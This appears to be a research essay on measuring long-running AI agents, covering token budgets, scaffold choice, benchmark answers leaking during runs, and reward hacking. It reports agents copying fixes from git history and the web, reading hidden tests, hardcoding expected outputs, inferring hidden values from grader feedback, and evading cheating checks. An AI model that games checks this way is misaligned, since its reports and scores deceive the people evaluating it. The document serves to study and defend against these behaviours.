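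A token cap also shortens the measured time horizon, because it cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared how long each cyber and software task takes a human with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it. Tokens rose as human time to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times the tokens. When AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models' 80% horizon on cyber tasks rose from about two hours to 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, which made the past year's trend about 60% steeper, so a published doubling time depends partly on the token budget.

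AISI set the 2.5-million-token cap because, without it, the models succeeded so often on the available tasks that AISI could not calculate their time horizons. The cap keeps results comparable across models but understates every model's time horizon.

On software benchmarks, AISI reports that raising the budget from one million tokens to 10 million improved performance by about 25%. But McFadyen and colleagues found little left to gain beyond the largest budgets already in common use. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the budget from 16 million tokens to 30 million added 0.3 points, far less than the agent gained from being allowed to resubmit. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose 11.7 points between one million and 10 million tokens, though the study used only 12 of its problems and the gain varied widely between models.

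Comparing runs that used few tokens with runs that used many is not a valid way to judge the value of a bigger budget. Within each SWE-Marathon task, the runs that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and those that used the most passed 8.3%. Struggling agents keep using tokens, so high-token runs fail more often even if the chance to continue rescues some of them.

Evaluators can draw the whole curve of success rate against token budget from one set of long runs, by counting every run that hadn't succeeded by a given budget as a failure. This works if the agent would have behaved the same way under a smaller limit, but it might not if it knows the limit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation reminds the model of its remaining tokens after every turn, and an agent with two million left may skip careful exploration it would attempt with 50 million. Evaluators have to run such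 agents separately at a few budgets or more.

One point on the curve isn't enough to compare two agents, as an invented example shows. Agent A starts well but soon runs out of useful things to try, while Agent B gains seven points with every doubling of the budget.

| Token budget per run | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 10% |
| 4 million | 36% | 24% |
| 16 million | 39% | 38% |
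| 64 million | 40% | 52% |

A leads B by 12 points at 4 million tokens but trails by 12 at 64 million. An evaluator who tested only at 16 million would call them equal and miss that A has nearly stopped improving. A is still the better choice for a company limited to 4 million tokens per job. A government worried about well-funded attackers should look at the results for the largest budget tested and consider how A and B would perform with even more tokens.

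A budget of 64 million tokens can also go into one long run or sixteen runs of 4 million each. Splitting the budget helps if a fresh start gets the agent out of a bad approach and someone can recognise the best result. McFadyen and colleagues found that it worked best on self-contained questions and worst on tasks where the agent builds up files and other state. This suggests that the benefit of repeated sampling on short tests will be a poor guide to its benefit on long projects.

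### A common scaffold or each model's best?

Evaluators disagree about whether every model should run in the same scaffold. FrontierSWE, a benchmark reported on Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* page, runs all models in one minimal scaffold and gives them up to 20 hours per task. Supporters of this approach can argue that any remaining difference in scores comes from the models. If each model ran in a different product, a higher score might only reflect better engineering around the model. Elicitation effort also varies. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon paper and did less for the others.

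The objection to a shared scaffold is that it can suit some models better than others. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that developers' training can make models perform worse in open-source scaffolds. In the comments on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a LessWrong post critical of METR's measurements, one reader describes a general consensus that GPT models do better in Codex than elsewhere, and a reply points to METR's tests. But a shared scaffold doesn't always lower a model's score. The Center for AI Safety measured 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Terminus 2, above the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported.

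Much of this dispute goes away once the evaluator says what the score is for:

| Question | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| Which model does better with the same support? | One scaffold, the same tools and several matched budgets, then a second scaffold to see whether the order holds |
| Could this model do something dangerous? | The best scaffold anyone can find for it, with the budget raised until success stops rising |
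| Which product should a company buy? | Each product as sold, with the money and time the company would really spend |
| Does a notepad or planner help? | The same model, tools and limits, with only that part changed |
| How fast are models improving? | One scaffold and a shared range of budgets for old and new models |

When an evaluation tests for dangerous capabilities, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks them, because someone else may find a better scaffold or pay for more tokens. A high score is much stronger evidence that the capabilities exist, because the agent has already done the tasks. For someone buying the agent, it makes no difference whether its performance comes from the model or the scaffold.

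Evaluators who can afford it should run each model in both scaffolds, as Terminal-Bench and SWE-Marathon did for some models. If one model leads in both, the choice of scaffold probably doesn't explain its lead. If the order reverses, as it did for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, evaluators should report both rankings and state the scaffold and budget used for each.

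## Answers the agent can find during the run

An agent can also find the answers to its own test through the search engines and command lines its scaffold provides. "Contamination" usually means that a model was trained on the test questions and can repeat the answers from memory. In *run-time contamination*, the agent comes across the answers, or close copies of them, while it works, even if the model never saw the test in training.

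An agent with a browser can find test answers during a run even if developers filtered the questions out of the training data or evaluators used only questions written after training ended. For example, it can read a benchmark that went online a week after the model finished training, though the model can't have memorised it. What the agent can find also depends on its tools, its search engine and the date, so it can change without the model being retrained.

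An agent can already remember some of a test's answers and find others during the run, so stopping leaks during the run doesn't remove all contamination from an old test. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes research in which agents answered many questions from BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, after only a few searches. They apparently remembered the answer and looked for a page to confirm it. These very short runs disappeared on LiveBrowseComp, a time-sensitive counterpart.

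### Where the answers are

Complete copies of question-and-answer tests often leak onto dataset-sharing sites such as Hugging Face, and exam questions also appear on study sites and forums. Kirgis and colleagues cite hacking tests in which agents found solutions to the challenges in blog posts.

Software benchmarks have a bigger problem, because most of their repair tasks use bugs that somebody has already fixed. An agent can find the fix in the project's current source code or in the public record of the change. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) also lists bug trackers and package archives as possible sources.

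The fix may even be on the agent's disk. Benchmark authors usually copy a project with its full version history and reset the files to their state before the fix. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that a reset changes which version is displayed but deletes nothing, so the agent may still be able to read later versions without network access. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that were supposed to write code but instead copied it from leftover build files and a parallel source folder.

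Longer runs give an agent more chances to come across answers. If each search had a 1% chance of turning up the answer, ten searches would find it about 10% of the time and 300 searches 95% of the time. Agents also look for answers on purpose, mostly when they are stuck. In Gui's logs, they typically made an honest attempt first and searched the project's history once it stalled. Jain notes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a report from the coding-tool company Cursor, that deliberate attempts to find answers became more common when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. Evaluators have good reason to include that instruction in a multi-day run.

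### Exam questions on the open web

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They flagged a question whenever the agent retrieved a Hugging Face page whose address contained the benchmark's name. This happened on about 3.4% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 1% from SimpleQA and 2–4% from GPQA. In one logged run, the agent worked out its own answer, then found the official one and submitted that instead.

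On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents scored 10 to 20 points higher on flagged questions than on the rest. The flagged questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. Because only 3.4% of the questions were affected, this drop changes the overall score by about half a point, well below the 2.2-point gap between OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini that the paper gives for comparison. The check missed copies on all other sites, so the true effect could be larger.

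Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, checked the content of pages as well as their addresses. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent with readable logs, on six sets of medical questions and distinguished three grades of leak: a search result that points to benchmark material, a page with the question but no answer, and a page with the question and its answer. Only pages with both helped consistently. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent's provisional answer was correct 19% of the time when it reached such a page and 79% one turn later. The researchers counted turns without a provisional answer as wrong, which accounts for part of this jump.

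The amount of searching did not predict which tests leaked most. The agent averaged 14 turns on a set of 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found explicit answers to 2% of them. It averaged six turns on medical questions from MMLU, an older benchmark, but found answers to 8%. On MedMCQA it averaged 16 turns and found answers to 24%. How widely people have copied a test seems to matter more than how long the agent searches. On any one test, though, more searching still gives the agent more chances to find answers.

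Leaks can also be common but have little effect on the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam set. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can hardly have added more than two points. Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but the agent found explicit answers to only three of those 149 questions, which could add two points at most.

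### Repairs copied from the original project

The effects are larger in software. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, ran an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B on SWE-Bench Pro 60 times with the project history and the network open, and 60 times with both closed. The agent passed in 65.0% of the open runs and 50.0% of the closed runs. An audit of the logs found that it had used leaked material in 19 of the 39 open runs that passed. It had found the fix in the project's history in 17 runs, read the hidden tests in 13, and fetched source code over the network in seven, and in some runs it did more than one of these. The audit found no such cases in the closed runs.

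With 60 runs on each side, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 17 points, so the size of the inflation is very uncertain. The 19 runs are firmer evidence, because the logs record what the agent did.

In Jain's larger sample, an AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-Bench Pro without knowing which had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix, mostly from the public web. When Cursor closed the history and restricted the network, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

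These numbers imply that when agents copied an answer, they could usually have solved the task without it. Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix and passed in about 55% of runs, but its score fell by only 14 points when Cursor closed the routes. If its other runs were unaffected, it still solved about three quarters of the tasks on which it had copied the fix. The same reasoning gives about half for Liu and colleagues' agent. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct comparison. One frontier model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them (68%).

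Agents copy at such different rates across models and set-ups that no standard correction is possible. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test, closing both routes lowered Opus 4.8's score by four to five points at low, medium and high effort, and by eight to nine at the two highest settings. For the older Opus 4.6, Jain found a loss of under one point on SWE-Bench Pro. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) removed only the history and found a loss of 6.9 points for the same model and benchmark. Agents had opened the fix in only 4.7% of the runs with the history available, so some of the loss must have another cause, perhaps chance. In the same paper, telling the small model Qwen3.6 27B to inspect the history widened the gap between its scores with and without the history to 17 points.

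Training appears to explain much of the variation. Liu and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model on tasks whose history was still readable. The share of its runs that looked past the current version rose from about 5% at the tenth training step to 99% by the 200th, because runs that found the fix earned more reward. *SWE-Master* (2026) blocked such searches throughout training, and its finished model scored slightly lower in a test without the block. The paper suggests that the model had never learned to use the history this way.

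### Agents that guess they are in a benchmark

Some agents search for a published fix because they have worked out that one must exist. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing program. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on its machine, but the machine's image had been built after the bug was fixed, so it didn't appear. The agent inferred that a fix existed and went looking for it. Another agent in Jain's sample found a web page that mirrored the benchmark, including the hidden tests.

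Gui tested whether agents would search for the answer even when there was none to find. Nine models each attempted 20 tasks three times, with no network access and all later project history removed. The tasks came from a private collection based on three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Nearly every model searched for the answer at least once. In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that benchmark builders often copy a whole project and reset it to an earlier version, so the fix might still be in the copy. It then checked the history, the network and the rest of the disk.

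Gui defines an attempt broadly enough to include listing installed software, which can be ordinary engineering, and reclassifies those cases as ordinary on one task about a faulty build system. Excluding those cases, Claude Opus 4.8 made no attempts, although it copied fixes in more than half of Cursor's runs. A model's good behaviour in a sealed test is therefore weak evidence of what it will do when it can find the answer.

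### When looking things up is the job

Engineers search for error messages and doctors read papers as part of their work, so a test that bans all lookup is unrealistic. Dong and colleagues treat searching the live web as part of the ability being tested. Gui allows lookup except for information that dates from after the task's starting point or contains the answer.

Looking up information during a run usually counts as legitimate research, rather than retrieval of the answer, if it meets two conditions. Someone doing the job for real could have found the same information, and the agent still has to do the work that the score is supposed to measure after finding it.

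The engineer who first dealt with the jq bug could have read the manual, earlier versions of the code and forum posts about similar errors, but would still have had to devise a repair because no fix had been published. An agent that finds the published fix only has to copy it. If the score is meant to show that the agent can repair software, copying the fix counts as retrieval rather than repair. But some engineers maintain old releases of a product, and much of their work is finding fixes in the new version and applying them to the old ones. If the score is meant to show that the agent can do that job, finding the fix is legitimate, and the agent still has to make it fit the older code.

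PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, is a less clear case. Its questions come from the abstracts of research articles. Wang and colleagues found that Valyu, a commercial research agent that seems to draw on curated sources such as PubMed, reached leaked material for 78% of them. A doctor with the same question could find the same article. Finding it is a large part of the task if the score is meant to show that an agent can answer questions from the medical literature. But if the score is meant to show that the agent can interpret trial results itself, reading the article's conclusion lets it skip that work. A study site that lists the question with its answer key is not a legitimate source under either claim, because doctors have no answer key for real patients.

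Gui counts it as honest work when a model reproduces a fix it remembers from training, because the agent did not look for the answer, but the score still overstates how well the agent can repair unfamiliar code.

### Closing the routes, and what it costs

The most thorough remedy is to cut off the network. Dan and colleagues let the agent's machine contact only the server that runs the model. Earlier, with the network open, Claude Opus 5 had downloaded the project the task came from in 25 of 642 runs. On the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, with the network cut off, it still solved 99.4% of tasks, so frontier agents no longer need to look up the fix on tasks of this kind. They point out that a model may still remember these public fixes from training.

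Blocking network access prevents some legitimate work. Nine of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified became impossible to grade in Liu and colleagues' sealed environment because the tasks' tests contact outside websites. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans web access and acknowledges that agents then can't open links and images in some bug reports. Dan and colleagues also saw agents fabricate what they couldn't download. Several forged a software package the project needed, and these solutions passed on the agent's own machine but failed on a clean one.

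One compromise is an allow-list, which permits only named sites. Cursor's includes package registries so that agents can install a project's dependencies. But a registry may also carry a later release of the project with the bug already fixed. For a one-hour repair, an evaluator can probably list every site an honest agent would need. That is much harder for a job lasting several days, and each missing site makes the test less like the real work.

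Blocking particular sites restricts an agent less than switching off search, but it leaves more ways to find the answers. Han and colleagues found that blocking Hugging Face lowered overall scores only slightly, while switching off search cut some to less than half, so much of what the agents used, legitimate or not, was elsewhere on the web. Restricting an agent to trusted sources works only if those sources don't contain the answers. Valyu leaked none of the 100 MedQA questions, but PubMedQA leaked heavily because its source articles were in the library that Valyu searches. Dong and colleagues warn of the same problem inside companies, where an internal search index may contain the answers to a private test.

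Evaluators can remove later versions from a project's history and leave the earlier ones, which an engineer would normally consult. Cursor replaces the whole history with a single version until grading, so agents also lose the record of why the code looks as it does. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* instead bans the usual commands for reading history and fails any otherwise successful run that used them, which also penalizes agents that only read old versions. Removal can also fail without anyone noticing. Liu and colleagues were 240 steps into a training run when they discovered that the later versions had not been removed, and they now check for this before each run starts.

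Canary strings do little to stop an agent from finding answers during a run. They are unique pieces of text that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can exclude those files from training data. Search engines don't normally filter out pages that contain them, and Han and colleagues found copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA with the string removed. Both benchmarks require users to register before downloading them, but some registered users posted open copies.

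Private or newly written tasks have no published answers to find, which is why Jain prefers tests built from non-public code. But outsiders can't check a private test for broken tasks, and Cursor, which runs such a test, also sells coding tools. New tasks are protected only until someone publishes them or their solutions, and replacing them regularly is expensive when each represents a week of expert work. Releasing an agent's search logs lets others check for leaks, but Han and colleagues note that it can also spread the test questions further.

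### Scoring runs that found the answer

When an evaluator can't block every way for the agent to find the answers, the score depends on how the evaluator treats suspect runs. The middle row of this table is worked out from the published audits.

| Treatment | Qwen3.8-27B (Liu and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 (Jain) |
|---|---|---|
| Count suspect passes as passes | 65% | 87% |
| Count suspect passes as failures | 33% | 32% |
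| Run again with the routes closed | 50% | 73% |

Counting suspect passes as failures is too harsh, because it assumes that an agent that copied an answer could not have solved the task itself. Dropping those runs gives Liu and colleagues' agent 20 passes in 41, or 49%, which happens to be close to the sealed result. The two scores could easily differ in other evaluations. If agents look for answers mainly on hard tasks, as appears to happen in Gui's logs, the remaining tasks are easier and the score comes out too high.

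Rerunning everything in a sealed environment is the best solution, but it doubles the cost, and multi-day runs are already expensive. An evaluator who can't afford it should publish the first two rows as bounds on the score. If the audit caught every suspect run, the score without leaks probably lies between them. But audits miss some cases. Wang and colleagues' detector caught 83% of the explicit leaks that people had found in one question set.

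*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) makes detection more certain by hiding the solution in each of 89 command-line tasks and recording whether the agent opens it. Every recorded case is real, but the method misses cases where the agent finds an answer some other way. It measures how readily an agent takes an answer, and evaluators would still need a copy of the tasks without the hidden solutions to measure ability.

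### The same test a year later

An internet-connected test changes over a year even if its questions stay the same, because the websites agents can search change. A benchmark's popularity adds to the problem because people post copies, discuss the questions and publish worked examples. When Han and colleagues limited the Perplexity agents to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. Later pages had evidently been helping, though the filter relied on dates that some pages lack.

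Available answers can also disappear. Han and colleagues asked for several open copies of Humanity's Last Exam to be removed, and they warn that the removal may make their own results hard to reproduce.

Suppose an agent can solve half of a test's questions unaided and copies any answer it finds. If it can find answers to 5% of the questions, it scores 52.5%. If it can find 25% a year later, it scores 62.5%, even though its ability hasn't changed. Someone who compared last year's agent with this year's would credit the whole ten-point gain to the new model.

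If last year's model is still available, evaluators can run the old agent again alongside the new one to see how much of the gain comes from changes in the web. This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the new agent may also be better at finding answers. Liu and colleagues' model with nine billion parameters exploited the open environment much less often than their model with 27 billion. Evaluators who want a clean comparison across years need to save the pages that agents may search or keep the test offline.

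## Agents that exploit the grader

An agent that copies a published fix at least submits code that works. Agents can also pass a test with work that doesn't do the job, by exploiting a weakness in the grader. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, collected 3,632 runs in which agents did this on command-line tasks. In 2,243 of them, the agent submitted something that passed the tests but contained no real logic. In 1,071, it made up the expected output without computing it. Less often, agents read the grader's code or answer key, replaced system tools that the grader relied on, or manipulated a timer or counter. (One run can fall into several of these categories.)

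### Why longer tasks invite shortcuts

Test designers can often remove the obvious shortcuts from a short test before release. Desai and colleagues argue that this gets much harder when runs last for hours. The agent has time to inspect its files, the visible tests and any part of the grader it can reach, and to try one shortcut after another. Several exploit attempts in SWE-Marathon took more than 30 steps.

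The grader for a long task also has more parts. Checking a multiple-choice answer takes one comparison, but the grader for the Slack clone combines its browser-using agent with 129 tests of the program's interface and further tests of its chat gateway and crash recovery. Each part depends on files, tools or running programs that the agent being tested may be able to influence.

Shortcuts also save more work on long tasks. In SWE-Marathon, exploit attempts used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. Rewriting Kubernetes takes far more effort than writing a small parser, but fooling a badly protected test suite may be about as easy for one as for the other.

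*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives agents 15 minutes for jobs such as searching server logs or training a small model. Its harder versions make the tasks more difficult to complete honestly but leave the available shortcuts unchanged. Honest successes took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder versions, compared with 12 on the easier ones, and all 13 models took shortcuts more often. OpenAI's o3 went from 11.8% of runs to 19.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from none to 1.8%. The models tested are older ones.

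Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, but their rate jumped at five. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see, so the agent can no longer confirm that its work is right. The jump may therefore have more to do with lost feedback than with length. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the size of the jump is uncertain.

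*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used much larger programs, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests combined the features. A database might pass the visible tests for joining tables and for grouping rows, then fail a hidden test that does both. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests at every program size, but the 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code.

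Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. One agent did submit a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the outputs of the visible tests. But an honest programmer can also write features that work separately but fail when combined, and the gap was largest for the weakest models, which suggests that much of it came from poor engineering. Program size also explained only about a fifth of the variation.

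### The audit of SWE-Marathon

Desai and colleagues looked for reward hacking in all 1,300 SWE-Marathon runs. A language model read each run's log, submitted files and grader output, then gave the run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. It based the score on what the agent did rather than how the agent described its work. A score near 0 meant honest engineering. A score of 0.3 meant the agent had taken a first step towards an exploit, such as probing the grader or opening a solution file, and a score of 0.85 or above meant the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass.

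| Finding | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one exploit-like action | 179 | 13.8% |
| Bypass in the submitted work | 132 | 10.2% |
| Bypass that earned a pass | 0 | 0% |

Agents attempted bypasses on 15 of the 20 tasks and submitted them on ten. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and none for MiniMax M2.7. The scaffold may also matter, since hacking accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's diagnosed failures in Terminus 2 and 24% in Codex.

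In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the Kubernetes rewrite for about 25 steps, concluded that the job was infeasible, and switched to a plan to make the test suite report success. The grader's checks on its own tests and build tools caught this. In another run, Gemini 3.5 Flash legitimately built much of a WebAssembly interpreter. But instead of writing the part that rejects faulty programs, it wrote code that recognised those in the visible tests. The grader rebuilt its tests from the specification before scoring, so the memorised answers no longer matched.

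The audit therefore found many attempts at hacking but no inflated scores. Hacking may have lowered some scores, if an agent gave up on a task it could have finished honestly.

The zero in the last row is less certain than the other two figures. An exploit that neither the grader nor the auditing model detected would look like an ordinary pass, and nobody has measured how often the audit misses one. Desai and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds.

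Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, separate three questions that a single hacking rate combines: whether the test left a shortcut open, whether the agent used it, and whether using it raised the score. An agent may read a hidden file without using what it finds, or copy exposed answers without getting credit for them. Shao and colleagues measure inflation as the agent's score with the shortcut minus its score without it. In the five cases where they had both scores, the difference was between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had already confirmed a shortcut in each of these cases, so the figures show how much a shortcut can inflate the score on one task but are weak evidence about whole leaderboards.

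### How many graders are exploitable

The SWE-Marathon audit recorded what agents did without being told to cheat. Bercovich and colleagues tested the graders rather than the agents' inclinations by telling agents to look for ways to pass without doing the work. They used three frontier models on 1,860 tasks from five terminal-agent benchmarks. After more than 40,000 trials and a second round on the tasks that seemed most exploitable, they confirmed that 331 tasks, or 18%, could be exploited. The share ranged from 13% in OpenThoughts-TB-dev to 24% in Terminal-Bench Pro. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from largely the same team, puts the total at 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16%.

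Even when told to hack, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task properly in 42% of its second-round runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in under 2%. The same exploitable grader could therefore inflate one model's score far more than another's. In an ordinary evaluation, cheating inflates a score only if the grader has a weakness and the agent exploits it. In SWE-Marathon, agents tried to cheat, but the graders apparently stopped them. A benchmark with weak graders may still give sound scores for an agent that rarely cheats, but inflated scores for one that cheats more often.

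### Hidden answers inferred from the score

Agents can also learn about the hidden answers from their scores, without touching the grader's files. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (July 2026) has 134 tasks on which agents work for at least 12 hours, submitting versions of their work to a grader in a separate container and receiving feedback. While building the benchmark, the team found several agents exploiting that feedback.

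One task was to predict the flow of a fluid behind a cylinder, and the grader reported the error on every test case. Over more than 400 submissions, an agent used these errors to work out the hidden values, then submitted a table of them. The table scored a perfect 1.000, while the best submission based on physics scored 0.165.

In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent made its program's results more variable after recognising that this raised the chance of a lucky score. Its best score in 311 submissions was 1,501, but its average was 484. A benchmark that keeps the best score therefore rewards frequent submissions and variable results.

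The grader for a simulated walking robot had a related weakness, because it used the same episode every time. One agent's controller scored 301.5 on that episode but averaged about 12 over 100 episodes the agent ran itself. In a programming task, the checks against cheating skipped one trusted folder, and an agent moved a forbidden solution into it. That solution scored 0.980, compared with 0.121 for the best honest one.

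The team caught these faults during development, so they are not results of the finished benchmark. The team revised or removed the affected tasks, made the feedback less revealing and graded variable behaviour over several hidden random seeds. However, *EdgeBench* still plots each agent's best score so far. This curve keeps any lucky high score and can never fall, so part of the improvement it shows over 12 hours may be luck. Regrading each agent's best submission on fresh seeds would show how much of the improvement is due to luck.

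### Asking agents not to cheat

Telling agents not to exploit the test takes almost no effort, so evaluators have good reason to try it first. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on three kinds of prediction task built from artificial data. Each had a flaw in its public test set that agents could use to raise their scores, while a hidden test set lacked the flaw. In one, the same users or devices could appear in both the training and test data, so an agent could look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. Two language models judged the runs and classed 57.1% of them as reward hacking.

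Adding a rule against such shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to write down whether each experiment was valid as they logged it. Agents hacked in 40 of 71 runs with this request and 35 of 63 without it, about 56% in both cases.

The reflection test followed a promising pilot on a different task, in which cheating fell from two of three runs to none of three after an instruction to log experiments was added. All the agents in BaitBench were told to log their experiments, and most of them hacked anyway. In the runs that both judges classed as hacking, six of the seven agents nearly always wrote something that showed some awareness of the shortcut, but still submitted the result.

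BaitBench's 57% isn't comparable with the rates in the Reward Hacking Benchmark, which ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For that benchmark, Thaman counted actions such as tampering with the grader, faking intermediate steps and reading files meant only for grading. BaitBench's judges also counted ordinary optimisation that relied on the flaw. Without the extra rule, nobody had told the agents not to use a device's identity to predict its values, and many human analysts would have used it too.

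BaitBench's tasks are small, and instructions may work better or worse in longer agent runs. Desai and colleagues cite experience from FrontierSWE that such prompts stop working once agents have hours to work. METR (2026) believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often agents cheat. A clear rule is still worth including, if only because it helps reviewers decide which runs broke it.

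### What a hacked pass is worth

When METR's reviewers confirm that an agent cheated in a flagged run, they normally change its pass to a failure. In June 2026 this scoring rule determined the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, Sol used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR detected such behaviour more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

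| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave out | 71 hours, highly uncertain |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours |

Counting the attempts as failures shows what Sol achieved by permitted means in that set-up, but the model might have completed some of those tasks without cheating, as with copied fixes. Counting them as successes assumes that it could have completed them all. Excluding them probably leaves an easier set of tasks. Both of the larger figures are also far above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements. Of the three figures, 11.3 hours is the easiest to defend, as long as readers take it as a measure of what Sol did without cheating and not as a limit on what it can do.

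### What a missed hack does to the score

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs and passes 300, of which 30 are hacks. Reviewers detect 24 of the 30 and count them as failures, which lowers the score from 30.0% to 27.6%. The true score is 27.0%. The remaining error of 0.6 points is smaller than the standard error, which is about 1.4 points even if all the runs are independent.

The same six missed hacks can distort a time horizon far more. If only 20 of the runs were on the longest tasks, each 16 hours long, and the agent passed ten, those runs alone would put its 50% horizon at 16 hours. If one of the ten passes is an undetected hack, the true success rate is 45%. The horizon then falls to about 11.4 hours on a curve as gentle as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6, where each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.41. With three undetected hacks, it falls to about 5.6 hours. METR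 also uses results on shorter tasks to fit its curves, which would reduce the effect. But missed hacks are probably concentrated in the longest tasks, where it is hardest to succeed without cheating.

Reviewers can also reject honest work. Shao and colleagues compared their auditing model with human labels on a science benchmark. The model caught 29 of 38 hacks and wrongly flagged two of 12 honest runs. Its flags were correct 94% of the time, mainly because most runs in the sample were hacks. At the same error rates, it would catch 23 of the 30 hacks among the example's 300 passes and fail 45 honest runs. The corrected score would be 23.2%, further from the true score than the uncorrected 30.0%. Two errors in 12 runs give only a very rough estimate of the error rate, but they are a good reason to have people confirm each flag before changing a score, as METR does.

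Evaluators can estimate how many hacks the review missed by closely reading a random sample of the unflagged passes. If they read 100 of the 276 and find two hacks, the whole set probably contains five or six, which brings the estimate back to about 27.0%. On the longest tasks, they can read all ten passes.

### Which repairs work on long tasks

Hidden tests stop an agent from passing by memorising the cases it can see, as the 2,900-line compiler did. They don't work if the agent can access them or work out their contents from repeated scores, as in EdgeBench's fluid task. Hiding every test would also make a long job harder to specify. Desai and colleagues kept some tests visible because agents without any feedback might need instructions that cover every detail.

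Separating the grader from the agent's workspace protects the grader's files and tools without making honest work harder. EdgeBench copies each submission into a fresh container that the agent can't enter, runs the hidden tests there and then destroys the container. Thaman tested a broader package that restricted which files agents could read, protected the grading code and checked submissions more strictly. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while task success stayed at about 83%. This is much stronger evidence than BaitBench provides for instructions, so an evaluator who can make only one change should probably separate the grader. Blocking internet access is not a substitute, because the exploit attempts in SWE-Marathon took place entirely on the agent's own machine. A separate grader will still accept a hollow program if its tests are too weak to expose it.

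Limits on submissions make it harder for agents to infer the hidden answers. EdgeBench caps the number of submissions and makes agents wait between them, but the detail in each reply matters as much. Over 400 submissions, a grader that reports the error on each of 100 cases gives the agent 40,000 numbers, while one that reports only pass or fail gives it 400 yes-or-no answers. But sparse feedback also slows down honest agents, and a test of how agents learn from feedback can't remove much of it.

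In adversarial review, developers look for a benchmark's weaknesses before releasing it. SWE-Marathon's maintainers had agents attack each task and recorded 12 exploits that they found and fixed. Zhong and colleagues automated the process with three agents. One attacks the grader, another patches it, and a third tries to solve the task honestly to check that the patch hasn't made the grader too strict. This cut the success rate of publicly known exploits from 62% to zero on KernelBench, whose tasks involve writing fast code for graphics chips, but only from 50% to 39% on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks.

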